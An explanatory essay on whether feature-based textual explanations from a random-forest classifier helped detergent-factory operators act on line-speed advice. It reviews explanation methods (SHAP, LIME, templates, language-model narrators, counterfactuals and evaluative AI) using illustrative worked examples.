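# Do textual explanations built from a classifier's features help factory operators act on its advice?

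## What were the factory operators shown?

Some factories run software that advises machine operators on how to set their machines. A trained model processes live data from the production line, and the software turns the model's output into a recommendation. A textual explanation is a sentence shown beside the recommendation that gives reasons for it. These reasons usually come from the model's inputs, such as weight, speed or temperature. Designers add explanations in the hope that operators will act more sensibly on advice when they can see what it is based on.

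Kernan Freire, He and colleagues (2024), in *Factory Operators' Perspectives on Cognitive Assistants for Knowledge Sharing*, describe a system of this kind that they tried out in a detergent factory. Their study was mostly about helping operators pass on what they know, and advice on machine speed was a small part of it. The sentence that came with the advice is a very plain example of a textual explanation, but it is far from obvious that reading it helps an operator.

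### The line and its speed

*LLM-Powered Cognitive Assistants for Knowledge Sharing among Factory Operators* (Kernan Freire, 2025), a doctoral dissertation from the same project, describes the main factory, which is in Enschede in the Netherlands. Machines on a line supply empty cans, label them, fill them with detergent, cap them, weigh them and pack them. A line can switch between more than a hundred kinds of detergent as orders come in. The factory works around the clock in three eight-hour shifts, and usually two operators look after a whole line. They set it up for each product, keep it running and deal with frequent problems.

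Operators control the speed of the line, among other things. A faster line fills more canisters per shift, but one operator told the researchers that some products have to run slower because they foam. Managers had noticed that operators reached very different speeds, and many operators did not know how well their colleagues did with the same product, or how they did it. Kernan Freire doubts that such gaps in performance have a single cause, and lists intelligence, skill, motivation, training and reluctance to share knowledge as possible contributors. These all concern the operator, but if part of the gap came from the product or the state of the line that day, telling an operator to go faster would sometimes be bad advice.

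### From line data to a recommendation

To help operators reach higher speeds, the researchers used historical data to train a classifier, a model that assigns each case to one of several categories. Here a case is the state of the line at a given moment, and the categories are three pieces of advice: increase the speed, decrease it, or take no action. The numbers that describe a case are its features. They include the weight of the last canister and the gap between the current speed and the highest speed on record for the product.

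A training program builds a classifier's rules from past cases whose correct category is already known, so that the rules reproduce those categories as well as possible. The classifier's advice therefore depends on how those cases were labeled. If the label "increase" marked moments when an operator sped up, the classifier would reproduce operators' habits, good and bad. Its output would be closer to sound advice if the label marked moments when a faster run turned out well. Kernan Freire and colleagues do not report which labels they used, what the features were, or how often the classifier was right.

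The classifier was a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the features. In an invented example, the first question might be whether the last canister weighed more than 50 grams over some limit. If it did, the next question might be whether the line is running well below the product's record speed. If so, the branch ends at "increase".

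One such tree is easy to read but not very reliable, because a small change in the training data can produce quite a different tree. A random forest therefore combines many trees, often hundreds. The training program builds each tree from a random sample of the past cases and considers only a few randomly chosen features at each question. This makes the trees differ, so their errors partly cancel. Each tree assigns a new case to a category, and the forest outputs the most common one.

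The forest gains this reliability but no longer has a reason that one can read off. If 340 of 500 trees end at "increase", they got there along many different branches, so no single series of questions explains the result. A reason short enough for a phone screen has to come from a further step, in which some method takes the finished classifier and the case at hand and works out which features mattered. The result is called an after-the-fact, or post hoc, explanation. It is constructed from outside the classifier and can be a good or bad account of it.

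The detergent study belonged to an EU-funded project called COALA, which built a tool for producing such explanations, the "WHY engine". According to AI4Europe's *The WHY-Engine backend including the REST API*, the engine receives a trained model, a file describing its features, and one case with a value for every feature. It converts the classifier into a common internal format and then searches for explanations of the case. The output is machine-readable but hard to understand without training in data science, so the assistant's dialogue software has to turn it into a message. It is unclear whether the speed advice used this engine. Kernan Freire and colleagues do not mention it, and their explanatory sentence may have been produced in a simpler way.

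### The sentence

The one sample printed in the paper recommends a higher speed because the last canister weighed 123 grams over the threshold and the difference from the product's historical maximum speed was 15 TAKT.

After capping, a weight checker weighs each canister and stops the line if one falls below a set limit. The threshold in the sentence is presumably that limit, so a canister 123 grams above it would not stop the line. Perhaps faster filling makes canisters lighter, and the operator can use up the 123 grams of slack. That link is a guess, though, because the sentence contains only the weight and the recommendation, and an operator has to work out how they are connected. Whether 123 grams is a lot of slack also depends on the size of the canister.

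The 15 TAKT is presumably how much slower this product is running now than it did at some point in the records. Kernan Freire and colleagues do not define the unit. In manufacturing, "takt" ordinarily means the time allotted to each item, so a smaller takt means a faster line. Here it seems to measure speed instead, maybe in canisters per minute, and the operators at the plant probably knew what it meant.

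Both numbers are facts about the line that an operator could in principle check. Their connection to the classifier's output is less clear, because the researchers describe the explanation only as "based on the model features used". The explanation could equally be a sentence that picks out the features with the most influence on this particular recommendation or one that always reports the same two features, regardless of how the forest reached its result.

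### How the researchers tried it out

Over two years, the researchers tried four versions of an assistant for operators, and only the third gave advice on speed. It was an Android phone app that accepted speech or text and had access to live machine data. Operators could also use it to record solutions to problems, view production graphs, open work instructions, and ask GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, questions. Speed advice was one of fifteen capabilities marked for this version in the paper's table.

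The researchers demonstrated the app to five operators and three managers. The operators could use it at the line however they wanted, such as to record or look up a recent problem. The managers sat in an office and did set tasks as if they were operators. They saved and retrieved machine settings with tips, saved and retrieved the solution to a problem, produced statistics for the past twelve hours, and asked the language model a question. None of these tasks involved the speed advice. The researchers then held interviews about knowledge sharing, ease of use, benefits, risks and possible improvements, and drew 60 comments from them for analysis.

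The headcount does not quite match the paper's table of participants, which has six rows for the third phase: three operators, one technician and two managers. Two managers and an operator listed under the fourth phase also have a note that they took part in the third. Counting the technician as an operator and adding the one from the fourth phase gives five operators, as reported. There would then be four managers, unless one of them appears twice under different numbers. So between six and nine people saw the app.

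Each operator had a prototype for only 15 to 30 minutes, according to the table, and Kernan Freire and colleagues acknowledge that nobody used the prototypes for extended periods during actual work. The paper doesn't include a count of the speed recommendations each operator saw, which could have been several or none in half an hour.

The study also contains no count of recommendations that operators followed or rejected, no comparison with operators who got the advice without the sentence, and no measurement of the effect on line speed. None of the comments that the researchers quote is about a speed recommendation or the reasons given for one. These gaps are hardly a fault, since the researchers set out to learn what operators and managers thought of assistants for sharing knowledge. But the study is evidence only that such a sentence can exist in a working factory, and provides no evidence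 either way on whether it helped anyone there.

Other documents from the project do not fill the gap. In a newsletter issued after its mid-term review in May 2022, COALA presented an advisory component that was to guide operators and managers at Diversey, the detergent maker, towards the best configuration of the line. The EU's public record of the project, CORDIS's *A cutting-edge intelligent assistant for training in manufacturing*, gives a target of cutting "change over time" by 15 to 30 per cent through shorter training. BIBA, the Bremen institute that coordinated the project, reported results in a press release, *New type of voice assistant for production works according to the rules*. For Diversey, it lists 30 per cent less time spent on problems and 50 per cent less training time. Those figures are for the assistant as a whole. The press release gives no figure for speed and does not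 explain how the others were obtained.

The team seems to have dropped the speed adviser. The fourth version of the assistant didn't include it, and by then the team had moved from tuning machines to solving problems, where operators saw the benefit more readily. Kernan Freire's dissertation describes the third phase with the same participants and 60 comments, but leaves out the random forest and its sample sentence. What remains is one line in the table of capabilities, "Real-time explainable machine settings advice".

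### What "help" could mean

Anyone who wanted to measure whether the sentence helped would have to decide what to look for, and there are at least three candidates.

An explanation might help the operator understand the advice better. For example, the operator could tell a colleague that the phone recommends more speed because the canisters are coming out heavy and the product has run faster before. Or the explanation might lead the operator to follow the advice more often. Adherence, the share of recommendations that a user follows whether they are right or wrong, is fairly easy to measure on a line that records its own speed. Or the explanation might help the operator decide better, speeding up when that is right and leaving the setting alone when it is not, which is usually called appropriate reliance.

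Understanding, adherence and good decisions can easily occur separately. Suppose that today's batch foams more than usual and that foam is not among the classifier's features. Both numbers in the explanation are correct. The operator understands them and follows the advice to turn up the speed, and the filler foams over. Researchers call this mistake overreliance, which means following advice that is wrong. An operator on the next line who sees the froth and ignores the advice on the phone makes a better decision, with an adherence of zero.

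Managers who want faster lines may see a rise in adherence as success in itself, and they will be mostly right if "increase" is nearly always good advice. Better decisions are much harder to count, because someone has to establish whether each recommendation was right. When an operator has left the speed unchanged, there is no faster run to compare with.

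## How is a sentence made from a classifier's features?

The operators' phones showed a sentence that mentioned a canister 123 grams over the threshold and a gap of 15 TAKT to the record speed. Several quite different procedures could have produced this sentence, and an operator could not tell from the wording which one did. But the steps usually follow the same order. Sensors and records supply the features, the classifier turns them into an output, a method selects or scores features, and a template or a language model produces the wording.

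### From the sensors to the vote

Many features are calculated from readings. The weight checker weighs a canister, and software subtracts the limit to get 123 grams. To get the speed gap, the software looks up the product's record speed and subtracts the current speed. The people who build the model choose these features.

It helps to keep the forest's vote count as well as the winning class. If 340 of 500 trees vote for "increase", the share is 0.68, which software usually reports as the probability of "increase". (Some libraries average a probability from each tree instead of counting votes.) This number measures how far the trees agree, which may differ from how often the advice is right. But it makes an explanation possible, because each feature can change the probability by a measurable amount, which isn't possible with the word "increase" alone.

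### Values, thresholds and scores

Three kinds of facts can go into the sentence, and they are easy to confuse because all of them mention features.

A feature's value is an input to the classifier. "The last canister weighed 123 grams over the limit" is true if the scales work, even if the classifier ignored weight.

A threshold is the cut-off in one of a tree's questions, such as the 50 grams in the invented tree described earlier. For a single tree, the thresholds a case passed on its way down fully account for the output. In a forest, one tree may cut at 50 grams, another at 80, and others may never use weight, so anyone who puts a single threshold into the sentence has either picked one tree out of hundreds or simplified a great deal. The "threshold" in the factory's sentence is probably the weight checker's limit, and is not a cut-off of this kind.

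A feature score measures how much a feature changed one output of the model, as in "the weight raised the probability of 'increase' by 0.15". This influence can't be measured on the production line, so some method has to calculate it.

The factory's sentence contains two values. The word "as" between the advice and the values suggests that the values influenced the advice, but the sentence includes no score to support this.

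### Shapley values

The best-known way to calculate scores comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's winnings among players who contribute different amounts. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee adapted the idea to trained models in 2017 under the name SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), treating the features as the players and the model's output as the winnings. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, call SHAP the dominant method for explaining single predictions from tables of data.

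The difficulty is that a feature's contribution depends on what else is already known. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the forest has only two features, and that the probability of "increase" comes out like this:

| Known about the case | Probability of "increase" |
|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0.30 |
| Weight alone | 0.40 |
| Gap to maximum speed alone | 0.60 |
| Both features | 0.80 |

A forest needs a value for every feature, so an unknown feature can't be left blank. A common way to treat the gap as unknown is to keep today's weight, substitute the gap values from many past cases one at a time, and average the resulting probabilities. The 0.30 is the average when both features take their values from past cases, so it is roughly what the forest outputs without today's measurements.

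Adding the weight first raises the probability from 0.30 to 0.40, a contribution of 0.10. Adding it after the gap raises the probability from 0.60 to 0.80, a contribution of 0.20. The weight's Shapley value is the average of these contributions, 0.15. The gap contributes 0.30 when added first and 0.40 when added second, so its Shapley value is 0.35. The two Shapley values add up to 0.50, the total rise from 0.30 to 0.80.

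With more features there are more orders to average over. Nanduri, Hussain and Bui (2026), in *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework*, a paper on power grids and buildings, give the general formula, which in slightly different notation is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the score of feature i, n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, including the empty set. The term v(S) is the model's average output when only the features in S are known, so the second bracket is the change in that average when feature i is also known. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. With two features it is always one half, as in the example.

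The two scores don't show the effect of combining the features, which an operator might well want to know about. On its own, the weight adds 0.10 and the gap adds 0.30, but together they add 0.50 rather than 0.40. The extra 0.10 comes from the combination, perhaps because heavy canisters affect the forest's prediction more when the line is running slowly. The formula gives half of this extra amount to each feature.

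The scores also concern only one of the three categories, "increase". Since the three probabilities add up to 1, whatever a feature adds to "increase" it takes from "decrease" and "no action". The 0.35 that the gap adds might come almost entirely from "no action". That would explain why the classifier favoured a faster line over leaving the speed alone, but would explain little about why it did not favour a slower one.

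Two features require four probabilities, but twenty require more than a million. TreeSHAP, a shortcut for forests, uses the structure of the trees to avoid going through every combination. KernelSHAP works with any kind of model and estimates the scores from a sample of combinations.

In the invented scores, the gap raised the probability more than twice as much as the weight did. A template with the weight in its first slot would still produce the factory's sentence word for word, and would do so even if the weight had lowered the probability. An operator who takes the first reason for the main one would look at the scales and miss the gap, which mattered more. A template that sorts the features by score isn't hard to write: "I recommend increasing speed, mainly because the line is running 15 TAKT below its record for this product. The canister weight counted for less."

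### LIME

The main alternative to SHAP is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), introduced in 2016. It approximates the classifier with a much simpler formula that only has to work for cases close to the case being explained.

The software makes several thousand variations of the case, say one with a canister 90 grams over the limit and a gap of 20 TAKT, and runs the classifier on each. It then looks for a weighted sum of the features, g, whose results come close to the classifier's probabilities, f. More exactly, it makes this total as small as possible:

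Σ π(z) × [ f(z) − g(z) ]²

Each z is one variation, and π(z) is a number that shrinks as the variation gets further from the real case, so the closest variations count most. A penalty for complexity keeps the formula short. The weights in the final sum are the feature scores.

Unlike Shapley values, LIME scores need not add up to the rise in probability. Because the variations are random, a second run on the same case can also give different scores. Nanduri and colleagues therefore repeat each LIME explanation ten times and measure how much the scores change. SHAP and LIME can both misstate what drove the model, and both produce only a list of feature names and numbers, which a person or program must then put into words.

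### Fixed templates

An explanation can be a picture instead of a sentence. *Towards transparent and data-driven fault detection in manufacturing* (2025) describes a system that combines a random forest with SHAP and shows factory operators a coloured picture of the most important stretches of a signal.

When designers do want text, a template is the simplest choice. They write a sentence in advance and leave slots for feature names, values or scores. The software only fills the slots, so the designer makes any claim in the fixed wording before seeing the cases it will apply to. If the wording is "I recommend increasing speed as...", operators will read "as" whether the weight was decisive or hardly mattered.

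*Automatic generation of insights from workers' actions in industrial workflows* (de Arriba-Pérez, García-Méndez and colleagues, 2024) uses a much longer template. At the test workstation, a worker feeds pieces onto a conveyor belt, a camera checks them, and a robot arm removes the bad ones. The classifier uses timings and counts to predict whether the worker is an expert or inexperienced. The data came from five workers over a week, and the random forest correctly classified 28 of 30 work sessions.

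The report on one session has five numbered statements. Statement 1 lists two features with significant values: an average output delay above 44.61 seconds (a bad sign) and more than 11.75 pieces taken to a buffer next to the machine (a good sign). Statement 2 gives the prediction, with 91 per cent confidence, that an expert did the task, and attributes it to the high number of pieces in the buffer. Statements 3 and 4 compare the worker with his or her own previous seven days and with colleagues. Statement 5 is the verdict that worker 7 "exhibits expert skills, but the manufacturing time needs to improve".

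Rules generate all this text, but they draw on different sources. LIME supplied the ranking of features. According to de Arriba-Pérez and colleagues, the bounds in the first statement are decision thresholds of the forest. This is a little puzzling, since a forest has no single threshold for a feature. LIME's software library prints ranges in this form by default and takes the bounds from the quartiles of the data, so 11.75 may mark the top quarter of sessions instead. The comparisons with colleagues come from separate performance indicators with their own cut-offs. The advice to work faster doesn't come from the classifier either, since the classifier only sorts sessions into expert and inexpert. A reader of the five statements cannot tell which of them explain the prediction.

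The ranking did show that the experts kept the buffer full so that they could feed the machine quickly, a useful detail that the instructions for new workers did not mention. With only three experts in the data, this could also be a habit they happened to share.

### Models trained on pairs of scores and text

Templates get repetitive, and somebody has to write a new one for each application. In their 2023 conference paper *Natural Language Explanations for Machine Learning Classification Decisions*, Burton, Al Moubayed and Enshaei tried training a language model on example explanations instead. To create the examples, they trained ten kinds of classifier on forty datasets and calculated feature scores with SHAP, LIME and two similar methods. Eight computer scientists then summarised charts of the scores in prose. Of 700 summaries, 469 passed an accuracy check, and these, paired with their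 scores, make up the dataset TEXEN.

The researchers used TEXEN to train T5 and BART, two language models from around 2020 that are very small by 2026 standards. The input is the probability of each category and a list of features with their scores. Before the input reaches the model, software replaces every feature name with a code such as F4, then restores the real names in the finished text. This forces the model to learn the general task instead of memorising particular datasets.

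The codes also limit what the model can add. A model that receives "F4, 0.35" has no basis for speculating about detergent. It also could not mention the 123 grams, because the input contains scores but no feature values. For the invented case, a text in the style of TEXEN might read: "The classifier labels this case 'increase' with a probability of 80 per cent. The gap to maximum speed offers the strongest support, and the canister weight also contributes positively."

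The model most often failed at grouping features and summing up, which are the parts of the task it can do freely. Burton and colleagues checked the output of several versions of BART by hand on 30 cases. Depending on the version, between 25 and 42 per cent of the sentences contained an error or made no sense, and sentences about "all the remaining features" were the worst. Their baseline, a fixed template, did far worse on automatic measures of quality. On BLEU, which counts runs of words shared with a reference text, it scored 0.05, against 0.14 to 0.18 for the trained models. But such measures show how closely a text resembles the experts' prose. The template could hardly put a feature into the wrong group, because it only copied its input.

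### Language models as narrators

Since 2023, much of the research has used large general-purpose language models to turn feature scores into prose. These models work from a prompt and need no training pairs of scores and text. *How good is my story?* (2024) traces the change from strict summaries of the numbers to narratives that also draw on the language model's general knowledge. In one of its examples, a narrative explains that a football team's many fouls lowered its chances of an award because people generally don't appreciate aggressive play. A feature score can support the claim about the fouls, but the scores can't be used to check the assumption about aggressive play.

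Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Me a Story!*, introduced a system of this type called XAIstories. For tables of data, they trained random forests, calculated the scores with TreeSHAP and passed the results to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The prompt contains:

- a description of the dataset and its features
- an explanation of how SHAP works
- the predicted category, and whether the prediction was correct
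- a table with the value and the score of every feature
- a request for a plausible, fluent story about why the model could have made this prediction, in at most eight sentences, using only the features with the largest scores and ending with a summary

When the advice appears, nobody at a production line knows whether the prediction was correct, so a factory would have to leave that item out.

Asking GPT-4 for a plausible story leaves it free to add details that aren't in the data. In one sample narrative, about a student the classifier predicted would fail mathematics, it mentions the student's poor health, which is in the table, and adds that this "could be affecting their ability to focus on academics", which is not in the table. Martens and colleagues acknowledge that the narratives involve assumptions, much as a person's account of the same scores would. Five of the data scientists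 in their surveys objected to this, and one complained of "postulating beyond the facts".

On the detergent line, the same freedom might produce the sentence "Canisters are coming out heavy, which suggests that the filler has room to run faster." The factory's sentence leaves the operator to infer this link between weight and speed. The link may be correct, but the narrator would have taken it from general knowledge about filling machines, because neither the forest nor the scores contains it.

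Zytek, Pido and colleagues (2024), in *Explingo*, gave their narrator a narrower task. The language model only rewrites an existing SHAP explanation, so that it has fewer opportunities to introduce mistakes, as MIT News reports in *Enabling AI to explain its predictions in plain language*. Its input is a list of triples, each with a feature's name, value and score, plus a line describing the prediction. For a house, one triple is (living area, 2,090 square feet, 16,382.07). GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, rewrote this to say that the living space raises the predicted price by about $16,400. The factory's triples would be (weight, 123 grams, 0.15) and (gap, 15 TAKT, 0.35).

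The narrator can still choose the order, the rounding and the tone. The user steers these choices by writing a few sample narratives. In the experiments, texts generated without samples got full marks for accuracy but were long and stiff. With five handwritten samples, the style improved but accuracy fell to 3.1 out of 4. The best overall result came from one handwritten sample and three generated ones that had passed an automatic check.

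That check is the second half of Explingo, a grader. It uses separate prompts to have GPT-4o compare the narrative with the SHAP scores and rate its accuracy, completeness and match to the desired style, and it measures conciseness with a word count. A live system could withhold any narrative with a low grade and show a chart instead. The grader agreed with human ratings of accuracy on 96 per cent of 50 test narratives, but the researchers had adjusted the prompt on those same 50 until agreement was high enough, so it may do worse on new ones. On one dataset about malicious PDF files, it gave every narrative zero for accuracy. Zytek and colleagues suspect that phrases such as "the larger file size" caused this, because the grader had no information about how large such files usually are. A narrator that called a canister "heavy" could cause the same problem.

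By late 2026 researchers were using newer narrators, but the procedure was much the same. Van den Bulck and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Anthropic, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o-mini from OpenAI, and two models from the French company Mistral. Each received the three features with the largest SHAP scores, along with the applicant's full profile and the averages for people with a favourable outcome. The averages give the narrator a basis for comparisons. One narrative describes a 48-month loan as "dramatically longer" than the usual 18 months or so among approved applicants. The averages support "longer", but the narrator added "dramatically". For the detergent line, the equivalent of these averages might be the usual canister weight when the forest's output was "no action".

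Van den Bulck and colleagues also distinguish narratives from descriptions, which only restate scores and values in prose. By that standard, Explingo's sentence about the living space is a description, as is most of what a template can produce. A narrative has to connect the features to the decision as causes and effects, and the scores alone don't include those connections.

Other recent systems divide the work among several language-model agents. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes MAINLE, in which four agents automate the whole process, and points out that none of them is assigned to find and fix problems in the text. The energy researchers Nanduri and colleagues use a single fixed prompt. They give an unnamed language model the prediction, the top features with their directions, and two figures for the reliability of the scores. The prompt requires five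 points, the last of which is any "concerning patterns or biases to watch for". Apart from the reliability figures, the input contains very little about such problems, so a model that has to list some will probably make them up from the feature names and its general knowledge.

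## What does an operator need to know before acting?

If the sentence on the phone is accurate, the operator knows that the canister weight and the gap to the record speed moved the classifier towards "increase". The operator still has to decide whether to turn up the speed.

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, separates these two problems with an example from medicine. A doctor who uses a diagnostic system has to make judgements about both the patient and the system. For the patient, the doctor considers which diseases could explain the symptoms. For the system, the doctor considers which inputs and calculations could explain the diagnosis on the screen. Most explanation methods help only with the judgement about the system. On the detergent line, an operator who wonders whether the filler can run faster today gets an explanation of how the forest reached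 its output.

The two judgements are connected, because an operator would have good reason to ignore advice based on a reading from a broken scale. But even if the reading is sound and the classifier looks sensible, the filler may not be able to go faster.

### What the decision depends on

Miller proposes that a good decision tool should help people find options, foresee outcomes and judge how likely they are, see who would gain or lose, weigh trade-offs, and understand how the tool works and when it fails. By Miller's reckoning, adding an explanation to a recommendation improves the understanding of the tool and helps a little with trade-offs, and that is all. For a single change of speed, most of these needs come down to five questions:

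- What will change, by how much, and how soon?
- What could go wrong, and how bad would it be?
- How sure is the system?
- What does the system have no data on?
- What can I check before I change anything?

How soon an adjustment takes effect matters more in some plants than in others. Hashmati, Wärnberg and colleagues (2025) interviewed five operators at a pulp mill for *eXplainable AI Interfaces With (and for) Expert Operators*. At the mill, wood cooks in chemicals until enough of the lignin that binds its fibres has dissolved. An adjustment typically takes several hours to show in the pulp, so the operators can't quickly check a setting by trying it. On a filling line, if a higher speed caused foam, it would probably show within minutes, and an operator could turn the speed down again.

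The question of how sure the system is often gets no answer at all. The EXPLAIN Project's *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, a guidebook from a European research project with 15 partners, warns that AI models often give predictions without any indication of uncertainty, which can mislead operators. A probability alone would not settle the matter either, because the decision also depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose that a successful increase yields 200 extra canisters by the end of the shift, and that a failed one, with foam all over the filler and a stop for cleaning, loses 600. If p is the chance of success, the increase pays on average only when

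p × 200 > (1 − p) × 600

so p has to be above 0.75. In the earlier example, 68 per cent of the trees voted for "increase". Even if that were the true chance of a successful faster run, the operator should leave the speed alone, although "increase" won the vote easily.

*Towards an MLOps Architecture for XAI in Industrial Applications* (Faubel, Woudsma and colleagues, 2023) describes how a model can get worse while it is in use. If a pump wears out, a sensor drifts, or the factory changes its material supplier, the relations in the old training data may no longer hold, but the recommendation on the screen looks the same as before. An operator who knows that the supplier changed last week also needs to know whether the model accounts for the change.

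### The sample sentence against these questions

Here is how the factory's sentence, with its 123 grams and 15 TAKT, measures up:

| The operator's question | In the sentence |
|---|---|
| What will change? | The direction, "increase", but no new speed and no expected gain |
| What could go wrong? | Perhaps a margin before an underfilled canister stops the line |
| How sure is the system? | Nothing |
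| What does it have no data on? | Nothing |
| What can I check? | Both numbers, if the operator can see the scales and the speed records |

The margin is the most useful part, but it comes from a single canister. A variation of 20 grams between canisters would leave a comfortable margin, but with a variation of 150 grams, the next canister could stop the line at the present speed.

The speed reason is weaker. It shows that this product once ran 15 TAKT faster, but not that it can do so today. There may be more foam, the detergent may be at a different temperature, or the raw material may come from a different batch. A record is also the best of all past runs, so almost any ordinary run falls short of it. One operator told Kernan Freire and colleagues that they always adjust to the product and the condition of the line, and that a modified machine sometimes allows a higher speed. A record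 set after a modification may therefore be a fair target, but if the machine had different parts at the time, the record may be no guide at all. Another operator wanted to know "if and how" colleagues had reached higher speeds, and the speed reason doesn't explain how.

These readings of the two numbers are inferences from the wording and from how such a line works. Temperature and raw material are plausible influences, but Kernan Freire and colleagues don't discuss them.

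### Features that predict and features that cause

A feature can predict an outcome well without influencing it. Suppose canisters come out heavy on days when the detergent hardly foams, and the line can run faster on those days. A classifier trained on past runs will then learn to use canister weight to predict whether a faster run will succeed. A high feature score for weight would correctly describe this classifier. But an operator who raised the fill to make the canisters heavier would not reduce the foam, so the line could run no faster than before.

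Measures of feature importance often rest on correlations, whereas operators think about how process settings affect one another. The EXPLAIN Project's guidebook describes this mismatch as a regular source of misunderstanding. An operator who reads "because the canister is heavy" will naturally take it as a statement about the machine.

Historical data from a factory make the problem worse, because operators have reasons for the settings they choose. For example, they slow the line down when it foams, so low speed goes together with foam in the records, and someone reading the data naively would conclude that low speed causes foam. Planned experiments avoid this. *Explainable AI for Correct Root Cause Analysis of Product Quality* (2025), a study of injection moulding, used data from an experiment that varied several machine settings systematically, and found that better feature scores led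 to the correct cause of quality changes. When experimenters choose the settings by a plan, a setting that predicts quality most likely also affects it. The detergent classifier learned from ordinary production, so its scores don't have this advantage.

### Counterfactuals and interventions

A counterfactual explanation describes a case in which the model's output would have been different. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed these explanations in 2017 for people affected by automated decisions, and wanted to help those people act as well as understand. For the detergent line, one might read: "If the gap to the record speed had been 5 TAKT instead of 15, the output would have been 'no action'."

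Software usually finds such a case by searching for the smallest change to the features that changes the output:

minimise dist(x, x₀) such that h(x) ≠ h(x₀)

Here x₀ is the actual case, x is an imagined one, h is the model, and dist is some measure of how different the two cases are.

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, object that a counterfactual describes a case that would get a different decision but not how to reach it. In their example, a bank approves a loan if salary plus five times the account balance reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 reaches only $200,000. The nearest counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But if people save 30 per cent of what they earn, a raise to $85,000 also adds $3,000 to the balance, and 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000. The $25,000 raise in the first counterfactual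 is therefore two and a half times as large as necessary.

It can also recommend a change that doesn't work. In their other example, a model of rice yields recommends planting at a higher altitude. But the temperature drops by about one degree for every 100 metres of altitude, and the colder air may cancel the benefit, leaving the prediction unchanged.

The same thing can happen on the filling line. In the counterfactual with a gap of 5 TAKT, the canister is still 123 grams over the limit. If every additional TAKT of speed makes the canisters 15 grams lighter, an operator who speeds up by 10 TAKT gets the gap of 5 but also makes the canisters 150 grams lighter. This puts them 27 grams below the limit, and the weight checker stops the line. The counterfactual correctly described the classifier, but it changed the gap while holding the weight fixed, which the operator cannot do with a speed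 control.

Karimi and colleagues prove that copying a counterfactual is generally reliable only if the features one changes have no effect on other features. They propose instead to search through possible actions, which they call interventions, work out everything each one would change, and recommend the one that achieves the desired output with the least effort. This requires a causal model, a set of equations for how each quantity affects the others. The method assumes that these equations are complete and that no hidden factor affects the quantities. Such a model is hard to build for a loan applicant. It may be easier for a filling machine, since engineers could measure how speed affects weight by running the line at a few different speeds.

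Unlike the applicant, who gets the loan as soon as the bank's model changes its output, the operator gains nothing when the phone switches from "increase" to "no action". The operator only cares whether the line runs well, and even a perfect answer about how to change the classifier's output would not help with that. But the causal equations behind the answer would be valuable, since the operator could use them to predict what a faster speed does to the canisters.

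### Why increase the speed and not leave it alone?

People who ask for a reason usually have an alternative in mind. Miller, drawing on a 2019 review, writes that explanations between people answer "Why A instead of B?", even if the person asking never mentions B, and counts this among their main properties. Faubel and colleagues expect the same from pulp-mill operators, who may want to know why the system recommends an action instead of the one they would have taken.

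The factory's sentence gives reasons for "increase" and mentions no alternative. Yet the right reasons depend on which alternative the operator has in mind. Take the invented scores from the previous section, 0.35 for the gap and 0.15 for the weight, and suppose that the gap took its share entirely from "no action" and the weight took its share entirely from "decrease". The effect of each feature on the lead of "increase" over each alternative is then:

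| Feature | Lead over "no action" | Lead over "decrease" |
|---|---|---|
| Gap to maximum speed | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Canister weight | 0.15 | 0.30 |

An operator who planned to leave the speed alone needs to hear mostly about the gap, while one who planned to slow down needs to hear about both features. A template could easily handle this by taking the operator's intended action as an extra input and subtracting one set of scores from the other.

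This kind of contrast is still a defense of the recommendation, because it gives the operator reasons why "no action" was rejected but none why leaving the speed alone might be better. Miller considers this a basic weakness of the whole approach.

### Evidence for and against each option

Miller himself proposes to stop giving recommendations in most cases. He compares two friends who both have good judgement. Bluster always tells you the right decision and then justifies it. Prudence asks what you have in mind, then gives you evidence for and against that and any alternatives you raise. At a talk, only three of more than a hundred audience members preferred Bluster, though the names favoured Prudence.

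Miller sketches an "evaluative AI" tool for diagnosing skin lesions that works like Prudence. The software highlights the three reasonably likely diagnoses out of seven possible ones, without choosing among them. When the doctor selects one, such as basal cell carcinoma, the screen lists the evidence for it (the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding) and against it (its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour). The doctor can look at the other diagnoses in the same way before deciding.

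Part of the case for this design comes from research on how experts decide. Miller cites Jenny Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists. Those who fixed on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions quickly settled on an idea and then looked for evidence against it. A recommendation with only supporting reasons doesn't provide the contrary evidence such a person looks for.

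One way to calculate the evidence is a measure called weight of evidence. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool that applies it to pictures of skin lesions. The measure compares how often an observation occurs when a hypothesis is true with how often it occurs when the hypothesis is false:

weight of evidence = log [ P(observation | true) / P(observation | false) ]

For the detergent line, the hypothesis could be that a faster run will go well. Suppose canisters this heavy occurred in 60 per cent of past cases where a faster run went well and in 20 per cent of those where it did not. The ratio is 3 and its logarithm is positive, so the canisters' weight counts in favour of the hypothesis. If foam was present in 10 per cent of the good cases and 40 per cent of the bad ones, the ratio is a quarter and its logarithm is negative, so foam counts against it. The factory would need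 to record foam and whether faster runs went well. It might need both records before any sort of explanation could be much use for this decision.

It is doubtful so far that such a tool helps people make better decisions. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) reports an experiment in which it did not improve decisions, and participants engaged only superficially with the evidence for and against. Miller had warned of this risk, since people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too. He also expects the approach to take more mental effort than a recommendation, and reserves it for decisions that are fairly important, come up rarely, and leave time to explore.

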